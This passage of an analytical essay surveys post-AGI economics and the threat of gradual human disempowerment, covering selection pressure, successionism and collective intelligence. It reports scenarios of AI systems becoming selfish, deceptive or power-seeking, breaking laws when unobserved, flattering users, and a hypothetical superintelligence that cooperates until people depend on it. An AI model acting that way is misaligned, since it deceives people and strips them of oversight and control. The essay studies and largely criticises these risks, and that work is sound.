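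Restrepo doubts that the preference would survive in many jobs. He asks whether a parent would refuse a sick child the best machine diagnosis because it lacked a human touch. In his model, enough computing power can make up for whatever a machine therapist or doctor lacks. This argument is convincing when the customer wants a result. But someone who goes to hear a friend play the violin wants that friend to play. A machine can't provide that, however much computing power it has, so services like this have no wage limit of the kind in the care example.

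*What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, raises a "relational sector" as one thing that might stay scarce. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Jacobs and Imas when they say that the effect of cheap AI work on jobs depends on further economic assumptions. An important one is how much of their income people would choose to spend on other people.

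If people spend 10% of all income on services that only humans can provide, labour's share of income stays at about 10% and wages grow as fast as the economy, even if machines do everything else. Such spending could support workers even in a very unequal society. Suppose 100 people earn one unit each today. In an economy 100 times larger, one of them owns all the machines and spends 5% of the total, or 500 units, on the services of the other 99. They would get about five units each. If the owner spent only 0.5%, they would get about half a unit each.

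Korinek and Suh likewise find that enough nostalgic jobs could keep wages growing after machines become able to do everything. None of these works measures how much future customers would spend. Present spending isn't a reliable guide, because most people who visit a human doctor today have no equally good machine alternative. Smith argues that people in a society with an average income of $10 million wouldn't hesitate to pay $300 for a haircut. They might not hesitate, but they would have no reason to pay that much unless they preferred a human barber or machine time was also expensive.

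Such work would change how people earn a living as well as how much they earn. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* describes a world in which connections to other people provide structure, identity and meaning, and its author fears that those who predict it are right. A lonely or disagreeable person can make a good living today as an accountant, but might struggle to sell companionship.

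### Living on property

Low wages don't have to mean poverty. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because people also receive income from investments. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Korinek and Juelfs express the requirement for survival as

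T + w ≥ c₀

where w is what a person can earn by working, T is income from other sources and c₀ is the cost of subsistence. As w falls, T has to rise.

The worker who could earn $8 a day but needs $20 is short $12 a day, or $4,380 a year. Covering that gap with investment income would require savings of $87,600 at a 5% return. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, capital earns about 40% a year after depreciation once machines can do everything, and at that rate $10,950 would be enough. In an economy growing this fast, ordinary savings could provide a comfortable income.

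But ownership does nothing for people without savings. Korinek and Suh's model can't show what would happen to them because it has a single representative household that owns all the capital and supplies all the labour. When wages collapse, that household loses as a worker and gains as an owner. In reality, a tenant with debts would lose wages without receiving the gains that go to a shareholder in a chip company.

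What people own would matter too. If land became scarce enough to push up the price of food and housing, someone with shares but no home might still struggle. Someone who owned their house outright would have some protection, and a landlord would gain.

People without property would need benefits, charity or a share in public assets. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, with its returns shared widely. Korinek and Juelfs prefer an unconditional basic income to benefits that require people to work. They think that once machines produce enough, society should let people stop working, starting with those who produce least and enjoy their jobs least. There would be enough output to pay for this, but whether the owners or a government would agree to share it is a political question. Barnett acknowledges that people could also lose their wealth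 through expropriation or violent revolution.

### Whether machines would respect human property

All this assumes that machines, or whoever controls them, would let people keep what they own. Hanson, whose emulation scenario depends on the same assumption, argued in his 2009 blog post *Prefer Law to Values* that it matters more to people that machines obey the law than that they share human values. He compares humanity to someone choosing a country to retire to. Retirees can manage without skills that the locals want, as long as the locals don't steal from them. If machines keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects people, robbing people would weaken a system that the machines rely on.

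*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, goes further and proposes giving advanced AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. An AI that people can switch off at any time has little to lose by attacking first, and people who expect an attack have a reason to switch it off. If the AI could keep what it earned, both sides might gain more from continuing to trade than from fighting.

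The wage limit weakens this argument over time. In the care example, an hour of human work saves the machine a tenth of an hour. If machines became a thousand times better at care than people, an hour of human work would save only a thousandth of an hour. The gain from trading with people would shrink, but their land would be just as valuable to anyone who seized it.

Hanson's argument avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on people being productive. But it does depend on machines being unable to remove people's legal protections while keeping their own. That would be technically easy, because people are easy to distinguish from machines. If machines had lent money to people or owned shares in the same companies, however, cancelling human property rights would leave some machines with losses, and those machines might resist. Even so, property rights haven't always survived a change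 in who holds power, and machines that ignore human claims might outcompete those that honour them.

Giving machines rights would also make it harder for people to live on the profits of machines, because an AI that owned its earnings would pay no dividend to a human owner. This is one of Smith's worries, since his argument assumes that people own AI and receive its profits. If machines owned themselves, people would need income from other assets, such as land, or from taxes that the machines agreed to pay.

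### People as useful servants

Gregory Stock, a biophysicist and writer, offers a different reason for machines to keep people, which is that people are useful to them. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (Stock, 2026), an extract from his book, he argues that a superintelligence would have little cause to fight us for the Earth. Machines would do better in the cold vacuum of space, where resources are practically boundless, and people need little energy by comparison. People already build power stations and server farms, manufacture chips and mine rare earths, and many of the cleverest neglect their families to improve AI. Stock suggests that an AI that wanted servants could hardly find cheaper or more willing ones.

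His description of how hard people work for AI's benefit is fair, but they do it because other people pay them and because robots cannot yet do all of the work. The wage limit also applies to servants. A miner is worth keeping only while feeding and housing the miner costs less than running a robot that does the same work. Until robots become cheaper, people would have a place, but no authority over what they were building.

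Stock does not expect AI to destroy humanity, but he describes how it could if it grew tired of us. It would cooperate for another hundred years while people connected it to everything they depended on, then switch itself off without warning. By then, people would have mass-produced intelligent robots and trained them to do everything humans now do, so humans would no longer be useful as servants.

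## The view that competition will push people aside

In Stock's story, people lose their place when a superintelligence tires of them. Other writers expect people to lose their place without any machine choosing it, because they think companies, governments and AI systems that depend on people will do worse than those that don't and will gradually disappear.

### The selection argument

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies Darwin's theory to AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. His argument has four main premises.

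1. Companies and countries that hand decisions to machines outcompete those that keep people in charge.
2. AI systems differ from one another, new versions resemble old ones, and some versions spread more widely than others, so natural selection acts on them.
3. Natural selection favours systems that promote their own spread, even at people's expense.
4. Safety measures won't reliably override selection, because competitors gain by weakening them.

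He concludes that the most influential AI systems will be selfish and that people will lose control of them.

Natural selection doesn't require genes. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Internet Explorer came with Windows, but people stopped using it as it became slow and unreliable, and Microsoft now builds its browser on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

"Selfish" describes a system's behavior rather than its motives. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass so that a grazing animal will eat it, but it bears the ant no malice. Similarly, an AI agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything that an agent told "don't break the law" can do, and it can also break the law when it expects to get away with it. If doing so is sometimes profitable, companies that use the first agent will tend to grow faster.

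How quickly people lose their place depends on how much they slow a company down. Suppose machine-run companies start with a tenth of a market and grow by 10% a year, while companies that keep people in charge grow by 5%. After t years, the machine-run share is

1 / (1 + 9 × (1.05/1.10)ᵗ)

which passes one half after about 47 years. If the machine-run companies grew by 25% a year, it would take about 13.

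Hendrycks doesn't expect people to stay relevant by adding variety to teams of machines. He notes that a jury may judge better than one expert, but not if it consists of adults and toddlers. He also argues from the history of AI that competition already erodes safety. People could inspect the rules that IBM's Deep Blue used to beat the world chess champion in 1997, but language models have acquired abilities that their developers neither planned nor expected. This history shows that developers have given up transparency to get better performance, but not that the newer systems are more selfish.

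### From advice to a nominal signature

Marlow Timber is an invented company that buys wood from sawmills and sells it to builders. Its five buyers place 400 orders a day. In the first year, AI software suggests a price and quantity for each order. The buyers check every suggestion and correct one in 20. By the second year they correct one in 200, and the manager finds that half of those corrections lost money. She tells the buyers to check only the largest orders.

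Then a rival lets its software accept offers by itself. The sawmills sell their best loads to whoever answers first, and Marlow's buyers are always too late, so Marlow's manager lets its software do the same. The software does better with many small orders than with a few large ones, and soon it places 4,000 a day. Marlow now needs only one buyer. Its bank insists that a person approve every purchase. In an eight-hour day she has about seven seconds for each, so she approves them in batches.

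She can still refuse an order, but she would have to explain why, and she no longer follows prices closely enough to do so without asking the software. Marlow has also stopped training junior buyers because it expects the job to disappear, so her eventual successor will approve purchases without ever having bought timber. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call this kind of decision "anticipatory disinvestment", and it helps bring about the change people expect.

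Nobody at Marlow made an obviously foolish decision. The buyer's signature still has legal force, but her judgment hardly affects what the company buys. The manager could restore her influence by slowing the software down, but Marlow would lose the good loads again unless its rival did the same.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend this kind of reasoning from single companies to whole societies. Their argument can be put in four premises.

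1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation.
2. Competition gives companies, governments and individuals reasons to replace people with AI.
3. As these systems come to need people less, voting, striking and choosing what to buy also lose their force.
4. The systems influence one another, so when one stops serving people, it weakens the others' ability to correct it.

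Their conclusion is that people could permanently lose the ability to influence their own future, and might not survive the loss.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people. If that income stopped going to workers, companies would have less reason to make what people want. States likewise depend on citizens to pay taxes, staff government offices and serve in armies. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated army would remove that check.

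Culture has had a similar limit, because an ideology that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. An ideology that AI systems could spread among themselves would not need human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became part of later models' training data. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, but it shows how culture can spread because machines reproduce it easily.

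A government could try to correct the economy by taxing AI companies and paying every citizen a basic income, which some economists propose as a replacement for wages. This would prevent poverty, but citizens would depend on the state while the state no longer depended on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people's safety would then rest entirely on the government continuing to care about them.

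People who are pushed aside could still live comfortably. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people get richer while losing influence over what happens, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure basic needs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence, and that dependence on AI need not lead to it. Marlow's manager, for example, depends on her software but could still hire and train buyers.

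Later papers disagree about where the process would begin. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that it begins with culture, because culture gives people the values they use to govern everything else. The paper treats the effects of social media algorithms on elections and political extremism as established, which is too strong. When Andrew Guess and colleagues gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election, the users' political attitudes hardly changed. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) emphasizes politics more. It describes governments that rush from one visible emergency to the next and don't notice that people are slowly losing their economic role. In this scenario, elections continue, but representatives only approve what algorithms recommend.

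The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with the argument and knows of no good solution. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Andrew Critch, who estimates a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, though nobody has data from which to calculate this.

### Bostrom's multipolar scenario

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that competition threatens the welfare of machines as well as people in a "multipolar" outcome, where no single power gains control after advanced AI arrives.

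1. No authority can limit how many digital minds exist or what they are like.
2. Whichever minds produce the most for their cost will multiply fastest.
3. Leisure, enjoyment and support for people use resources without adding to output.
4. Minds that spend resources on these things will therefore become rare.

A population of digital workers might start with equal numbers of two kinds, one that rests a tenth of the time and one that never rests and so produces 11% more. If each kind is copied in proportion to its output, only about one worker in 200 will still rest after 50 rounds of copying.

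Bostrom wonders whether competition could eventually eliminate consciousness, if unconscious systems did the same work more cheaply. He calls the possible result a "Disneyland without children", a thriving economy with nobody to enjoy it.

None of these arguments depends on a hostile machine. Marlow's software did what the company wanted. Kulveit and colleagues assume only that people and institutions follow their own incentives, and Bostrom's tireless workers may wish everyone well. Hendrycks does predict deceptive and power-seeking machines, but as a result of competition. The arguments are therefore hard to answer with better engineering alone, because a machine that follows its instructions perfectly can still replace a person.

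### Whether selection favours selfish machines

The computer scientist Yann LeCun denies that natural selection shapes AI. *The selfish machine* quotes his view that AI systems never needed a survival instinct because they didn't evolve as animals did, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) partly supports him, identifying training towards a chosen objective as the main pressure on today's systems. But users and developers also replace models that perform badly after release, and that kind of selection may become more important.

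*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) accepts that AI systems undergo selection but denies that this favours selfishness. Animals evolved to compete for resources, whereas people keep the AI systems that please them. Selection should therefore produce machines that are submissive, even sycophantic, and don't want power.

This is a good objection to comparing AI with wild animals. But Hendrycks points out that a machine that only appears useful, for example by flattering people, may spread as well as one that is useful. Being useful to an owner also doesn't protect anyone else. Marlow's software was useful to the company, and four buyers lost their jobs. So the objection weakens Hendrycks's claim about selfishness but doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument holds even if the machines are obedient.

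Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objected that Hendrycks reached extreme conclusions without a formal model, although biology and economics have many suitable ones. Researchers have since built formal models. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that people will at first decide which AI systems get computing power, and so which ones multiply. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models how AI behaviour and people's responses to it evolve together.

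Simple algebra shows the main point of the coevolution paper. Suppose treating people well costs an AI system c in growth, the resulting prosperity adds b to the growth of every AI system, and customers reward the well-behaved ones with extra growth r. If growth is otherwise g, then

growth of a well-behaved system = g + b + r − c

growth of other systems = g + b

The shared benefit b doesn't affect which kind spreads faster. Well-behaved systems spread faster only if r is greater than c, so people have to identify the systems that treat them well and reward those in particular. At present they can do this by cancelling contracts for the other systems or withholding computing power from them. These rewards will matter less if AI systems learn to maintain and copy themselves without human help.

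### Whether people can stop the race

Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented coordination could restrain competition, which would remove the pressure behind his first and fourth premises. But understanding the problem would not be enough. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), companies know that replacing workers reduces what those workers spend, yet they still automate more than is good for them as a group. Suppose replacing one worker saves a company $20,000 a year but costs ten companies, including itself, a total of $30,000 in lost profit, shared equally. The company bears $3,000 of that loss and still gains $17,000, while the ten together are $10,000 worse off.

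Fear of falling behind can have the same effect. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) models a world in which anyone who produces less than average is penalized. In equilibrium everyone produces the same amount, so nobody is penalized, but the threat still drives people to rely on AI more than is good for them as a group.

A rule that binds everyone could change this. If all banks required a minute of human attention for each large purchase, neither Marlow nor its rival would lose loads by complying. Kulveit and colleagues regard such rules mostly as stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and countries without the rule may become the most powerful. Rules are therefore most likely to work where there are few competitors and each can check on the others.

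Military rivals may even want each other to keep people in command. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human authority on both sides may be safer than unchecked AI, because human control helped prevent nuclear war. An officer can doubt an alarm and refuse to launch. A country benefits if its enemy's officers can do the same, so it has a reason to negotiate even with a state it doesn't trust.

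Aligned machines could also defend human interests. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that represent people faithfully and can keep up with other machines. This challenges the step in Bostrom's argument from "costly" to "rare", because supporting people might slow a machine's growth only slightly. If machines that support people grow by 9.9% a year and others by 10%, the supportive group takes about 760 years to shrink by half relative to the others. Digital minds might grow much faster than this, but a small handicap would still leave many doublings in which to find a permanent solution. However, the delegates would have to be faithful and well funded from the start, and someone with no property or political influence might not have one.

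### Slow adoption, resistance and institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that competition will not make institutions surrender control quickly. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. They expect many future jobs to consist of controlling AI. They also doubt that careless companies win, since some self-driving car companies have lost their business because of poor safety.

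Naam's finding that AI handles shorter tasks in practice than on benchmarks fits this account. Slow adoption would give societies time to write laws and train people to supervise machines. But if companies with less human control still grow a little faster, delay won't change the outcome. The change in the market example is already slow, taking 47 years. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that good supervision is profitable is stronger, because it contradicts the idea that machine-run companies outcompete the rest. It is plausible as long as people catch errors that machines would miss, but Marlow's buyers stopped doing this.

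*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how people could lose the skills they need to supervise AI. It predicts a critical level of AI ability beyond which dependence becomes hard to reverse, and finds that perfectly reliable AI makes people most vulnerable because they never have to practise. It recommends practice without AI, similar to fire drills, and compares this with advice to airlines that pilots should fly by hand more often. The paper says that existing evidence supports its estimates of how fast skills fade, but not its prediction of a critical level.

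Other models are less informative. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) derives a collapse in human economic power, which it defines as people's share of labour income. But it assumes that wages fall exponentially as AI does more of the work, and its measure leaves out income from property.

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, denies that societies would drift into disempowerment without resisting. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out strikes, political movements and backlash. People act on what they expect, just as customers who believe a healthy bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. He uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval caused by people's belief that superintelligence is coming, which could begin long before it arrives.

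Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence policy and opinion, and states to predict and prevent unrest. Jedlička is right that the outcome is less certain than their account suggests. But his own example of modern weapons shows that conflict can speed up a race as well as stop it, since governments at war built them even though many people opposed them.

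Institutions also survive for reasons other than efficiency. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) applies the theory of multi-level selection, which distinguishes competition within groups from competition between them. A salesperson who steals colleagues' customers may do well within a company, but a company full of such people will probably lose to one whose staff cooperate. Competition between groups can therefore favour fairness and trust. This is the best evidence that Hendrycks's third premise is too broad, but it doesn't guarantee that the cooperating members will be people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) warns that teams of people and AI could outcompete all-human teams, even if the mixed teams' work expressed human values less well.

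### Noah Smith's change of tone

In a 2024 essay on comparative advantage, Smith argued that well-paid human jobs could survive AI. His February 2026 essay is much darker, and he writes in the subtitle that humanity's destiny is now "(mostly) out of our hands". It begins with his pet rabbit accidentally biting his finger. If the rabbit had been a tiger, he writes, he would be dead. People generally keep pets weaker than themselves, but he thinks that with AI we will spend the rest of our lives sleeping next to a tiger.

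The two essays contradict each other less than they seem to, because the earlier one is about earning a living and the later one is mainly about authority. A person could have a good job in a world that machines control. The tiger, a single strong animal that might attack, illustrates a different danger from the one in this section. The rabbit is a closer comparison. It does no useful work and decides very little, but it lives comfortably because its owner is fond of it and it costs little to feed. Hendrycks and Bostrom doubt that competition would leave many such owners.

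### Successionism

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for machines to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. Its supporters accept much of this forecast but don't regret it. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec used the title phrase to describe intelligent machines. Parents hope their children will surpass them, and he expected humanity to fade away like an elderly parent while its children sought their own fortune.

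In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, explained why he thinks succession is inevitable. He said that humanity has no common government or shared view of how to run the world, and that researchers will discover how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level. Over time, he argued, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. Sutton thinks people can choose to regard the machines as their offspring and be proud of them.

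Jürgen Schmidhuber, another AI pioneer, sees the change as part of the universe's progress towards greater complexity. Hendrycks quotes him as saying that humans "will not remain the crown of creation" and that this is fine, because there is beauty in belonging to something much larger. Weston and Foerster quote a similar remark about AI colonising the galaxy and reject it.

The moral case for letting machines succeed humans is stronger than its critics sometimes admit. If machines could have richer lives than ours, preferring people only because they are human might be a prejudice. Every generation also hands the world to descendants whose values it would partly dislike.

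But this is a reason to welcome new minds, not to give up our place to them. Children don't normally need their parents to disappear, and the people alive today haven't agreed to. Succession would also preserve little of value if the machines felt nothing, as in Bostrom's Disneyland. Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable depends on his premise that humanity can't act together, which supporters of coordination deny. Even if the claim were true, it wouldn't show that succession is good.

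Hendrycks accuses successionists of confusing evolution with progress. Evolution gave people a harmful appetite for sugar and a tendency to distrust strangers. It could also trap machines in endless arms races, which would harm the supposed heirs as well as us. He also argues that, even by the standards of those who want to reach the stars quickly, slowing down AI would lose at most a few galaxies a year, while a careless rush could lose everything.

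## How much groups of people and groups of machines gain from size

Forecasts that competition will push people aside assume that groups of machines will outperform groups with people in them. Supporters of collective intelligence hope that people can make up in numbers for what they lack in individual ability. Both views depend on how much a group gains from each extra member. That gain depends on whether the group is averaging opinions, searching for a solution or dividing up a large job.

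### The limit on pooling judgments

Suppose n people estimate the weight of an ox, and the group's answer is their average. Everyone's errors average zero in the long run and have the same variance σ², and any two people's errors have the same correlation r. If r is 0, knowing one person's error doesn't help predict another's, and if r is 1, everyone makes the same error.

The variance of the average depends on the n individual errors and on the n(n − 1) ways of pairing one person's error with another's:

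variance of the average = (nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²) / n² = σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent judges has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.2, a group of 35, about the size of the swarms that took the Raven's test, is equivalent to 35/7.8, or about 4.5, independent judges. A million people are equivalent to about 5, and no group can exceed 5 because m can't be greater than 1/r.

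| Correlation | 9 judges | 35 judges | 1,000 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.4 | 13.0 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The limit exists because each person's error has a private part and a part that everyone shares. Averaging cancels the private parts, since some people guess too high and others too low, but it doesn't reduce the shared part. If a thick coat makes the ox look heavier to everyone, the average of even a million guesses will be too high.

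Diversity and independence therefore matter more than numbers once a group has a few dozen members. Growing from 35 people to a million adds the equivalent of half an independent judge, while halving the correlation from 0.2 to 0.1 doubles the limit from 5 to 10. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) found that such upper bounds tend to be "remarkably low". Sharing estimates can make matters worse. Jan Lorenz and colleagues reported in 2011 that people's estimates of factual quantities became more alike, but no more accurate, when they saw one another's answers.

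The formula also shows how far a group's size can make up for its members' lower ability. A group worth five independent judges has a typical error about 45% (1/√5) as large as one member's. A single machine whose typical error was below 45% of a person's would be more accurate than the averaged judgment of a crowd of any size.

All this assumes that every pair of judges is equally correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that the limit does not always hold for groups with a more complicated structure. If 99 judges always make the same error and one judge's errors are unrelated to theirs, the average correlation is 0.98, and a simple average of all 100 is worth barely more than one judge. Giving the independent judge half the weight would make the group worth two judges, but it is hard to know in advance which judge that is.

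### Searching and dividing the work

Averaging would be a poor way to find a lost child. If a thousand people search a forest, it doesn't matter that 999 of them find nothing. The same is true of any problem whose answer is hard to find but easy to check. If each person has an independent chance p of finding the answer, the group's chance is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person independently has a one in a thousand chance of finding the right answer, the chance that at least one person finds it is 3.4% in a group of 35 and 63% in a group of a thousand. A group of ten thousand is almost certain to include someone who finds it. A vote among the same ten thousand would fail, because about ten people would have the right answer and the rest would outvote them.

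*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the difference with 15 AI models. The best model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, while a majority vote of all 15, with no check on the answers, got only 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the group would have reached that score if a clerk had looked up each proposed answer and rejected the wrong ones.

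Searchers still have to search in different places. If all ten thousand people tried the same method, their chance of success would be little better than one person's. But similarity among members limits a search much less than it limits averaging, because a single unusual member can solve the problem for everyone.

Divided labour has its own limit. Suppose a share s of a job has to happen in sequence and n workers can split the rest evenly. They can finish the job faster by a factor of

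1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If a tenth of a job can't be divided, 35 people work about eight times as fast as one, and a million work about ten times as fast. These figures leave out the time people spend keeping one another informed. A group of 35 contains 595 pairs of people who might need to talk, and a group of 1,000 contains 499,500, which is why large organisations have managers and departments.

Large human teams may also do a different kind of work from small ones. In a 2019 study of more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans found that large teams mostly developed existing ideas, while small teams were more likely to disrupt a field with new ones. The study was observational, so the difference may arise partly because some disruptive projects attract fewer people.

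In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, Petter Holme suspects that collective intelligence doesn't scale. This suspicion is therefore right about averaging but less convincing about science, where one correct proof or successful experiment can outweigh any number of failures.

### The Hong-Page theorem

The best-known mathematical argument for diversity comes from Lu Hong and Scott Page's 2004 paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their model, problem-solvers take turns searching for a better solution. Each one improves the current solution until they get stuck, then the next continues from there. The group stops when nobody can improve it further.

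Hong and Page assume that no solver always finds the best solution, and that whenever a solution is not the best, at least one kind of solver can improve it. They also assume that one kind of solver is better on average than all the others. Their theorem states that, with a large enough pool of solvers and a suitable group size, a randomly chosen group will almost certainly outperform an equally large group of the best individuals.

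The result depends on the pool containing many copies of each kind of solver. In a huge pool, the top performers are all copies of the best one, so they get stuck in the same places. A large random group will probably include solvers that can get past each of those places.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised Hong and Page's theorem. She showed that it was false as stated, and that once corrected it followed almost immediately from its assumptions. If every imperfect solution can be improved by at least one solver, a group that includes every kind of solver must reach the best solution, while copies of one imperfect solver sometimes won't. She also argued that the computer simulation published with the theorem showed the benefits of randomness, which Hong and Page had mistaken for the benefits of diversity.

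Given her criticism, the theorem can't prove that a hospital should choose varied doctors over good ones. The doctors on a hospital's shortlist aren't identical, and real groups may face problems where no member can improve the solution. In simulations by Patrick Grim and colleagues (2019), groups of experts could also do better than random groups when good solutions to a problem tended to resemble one another. Diversity may still help, but how much depends on the problem.

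The unrealistic part of the theorem describes AI fairly well, however. A company that runs a million copies of its best model has assembled the group that Hong and Page warned about. If the best model gets stuck on 10% of problems and the copies all work in the same way, a million of them get stuck on the same 10%. If the company added a weaker model that fails on 40% of problems, but for unrelated reasons, both kinds of model would fail on only 4%.

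### Small groups and the c factor

Some human groups may be better than others at almost everything. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they attribute this to general intelligence. Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in groups. *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* (2010) describes two studies with a total of 699 people, who worked in groups of two to five.

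Woolley and her colleagues gave 40 groups of three up to five hours of varied tasks, then tested another 152 groups on puzzles, negotiations, moral decisions and brainstorming. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single "c factor" (for "collective") explained over 40% of the differences in their scores. This factor was only weakly related to the average intelligence of a group's members or to that of its most intelligent member. Groups scored higher when their members were better at reading emotions from faces and when they shared the talking more equally.

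In 2021, Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others combined 22 studies covering 1,356 groups and again found a c factor. They reported that how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. The body of evidence is large, but several of the same researchers collected much of it.

Critics dispute both the factor and its causes. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data in 2017 and concluded that the tasks had too little in common to establish a general factor. In the same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies of 312 people in which individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. They found no benefit from taking turns more equally. If Bates and Gupta are right, the best way to build an intelligent small group is to recruit intelligent people.

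Even if the c factor is real, it doesn't show that bigger groups are more intelligent. Woolley's groups had at most five members, and the factor ranks groups against one another. It suggests that a badly run committee wastes some of its members' ability and could do better with better meetings. Nobody knows whether a group of a thousand could keep whatever makes a good group of four work.

### Two chess matches against the world

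Chess offers a rare test of very large human groups against the strongest individuals. In 1999, the world champion Garry Kasparov played one game online against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. Each side had about a day per move, and the World played whichever move got the most votes. Four young players recommended moves, and anyone could discuss them on a message board. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

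In 2025, more than 143,000 people played as a team, called the World, against Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player in the world, on Chess.com. Again each side had a day per move, and the World played the move with the most votes. The game was freestyle chess, which shuffles the back-row pieces so that players can't rely on memorised openings. Chess.com had predicted an easy win for Carlsen, but the World forced a draw on move 32 by repeating the same position three times.

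| | Kasparov, 1999 | Carlsen, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Players on the World team | Over 50,000 | Over 143,000 |
| How the World chose its move | Most votes | Most votes |
| Time per move | About a day | A day |
| Game | Standard chess | Freestyle chess |
| Result | Kasparov won | Draw |

The pooling formula suggests that the crowd's near-tripling in size doesn't explain its better result, since at a correlation of 0.2 both crowds are worth about five independent players. Viswanathan Anand, another former world champion, also beat a crowd of nearly 70,000 in 2024. Each match was a single game, and the opponents and rules differed, so the draw could easily be due to something other than size.

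Both crowds still played far better than their average member could have. Voting removes blunders that only a few people would make, and Carlsen said afterwards that the World had played very soundly but had not chosen the most enterprising moves. The 1999 team also had detailed analysis, which 15-year-old Irina Krush published with help from people on the message board, and voters followed her recommendations for most of the game. In effect, thousands of people searched for good moves and a few strong players checked them.

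The matches give less reason to think that people could keep up with machines. By 2025, a free chess program on a phone could have beaten either side. Chess.com bans such help in games between people, but nobody could be sure that all 143,000 voters complied. Even if they did, the crowd's draw with the best human came nearly three decades after a machine first beat a reigning world champion in a match.

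### What machines gain from copying

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones, all of which grow with computing power:

- They can take in and produce information faster. Current models can read several books in seconds.
- They can think faster, by working through steps more quickly or by exploring more possibilities at once.
- They can have far larger working memories and memorise much of the internet.
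- They can move to a different computer, perhaps while running.
- They can copy themselves exactly, including everything they have learned, and restore an old copy if something goes wrong.
- They can share experience directly. Identical copies can even average the changes that each has made to its network while learning.

Human groups lack the last two almost entirely. A thousand surgeons each need their own medical education, and each retires with experience that colleagues never fully acquire. A company could train one digital surgeon and copy it, as employers do in Hanson's emulation scenario. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if computing grew as much over the next decade as it did over the past one, each AI instance running today could become more instances than there are people on Earth.

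Groups of AI agents are one of four proposed paths from human-level AI to superintelligence. Many agents, each about as capable as a person, might form fully automated corporations that solve problems no member could solve alone. A central planner might direct them, or they might trade services in their own market. A human chief executive can't talk to every employee, so large companies need layers of managers, who lose some information when they summarise it. A digital chief executive might consult every employee directly.

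This is plausible, but much of it is untested. Genewein and colleagues attribute the strength of human organisations mainly to parallel work and the diversity that comes from specialisation. Machines already work in parallel, but their specialisation is often superficial because it consists of giving the same model different instructions. Genewein and colleagues write that it is an open research question whether a group of near-identical models can become more than the sum of its members. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 AI agents had exchanged messages with one another in a single incident, so large groups of machines already exist.

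### How similar the machines' errors are

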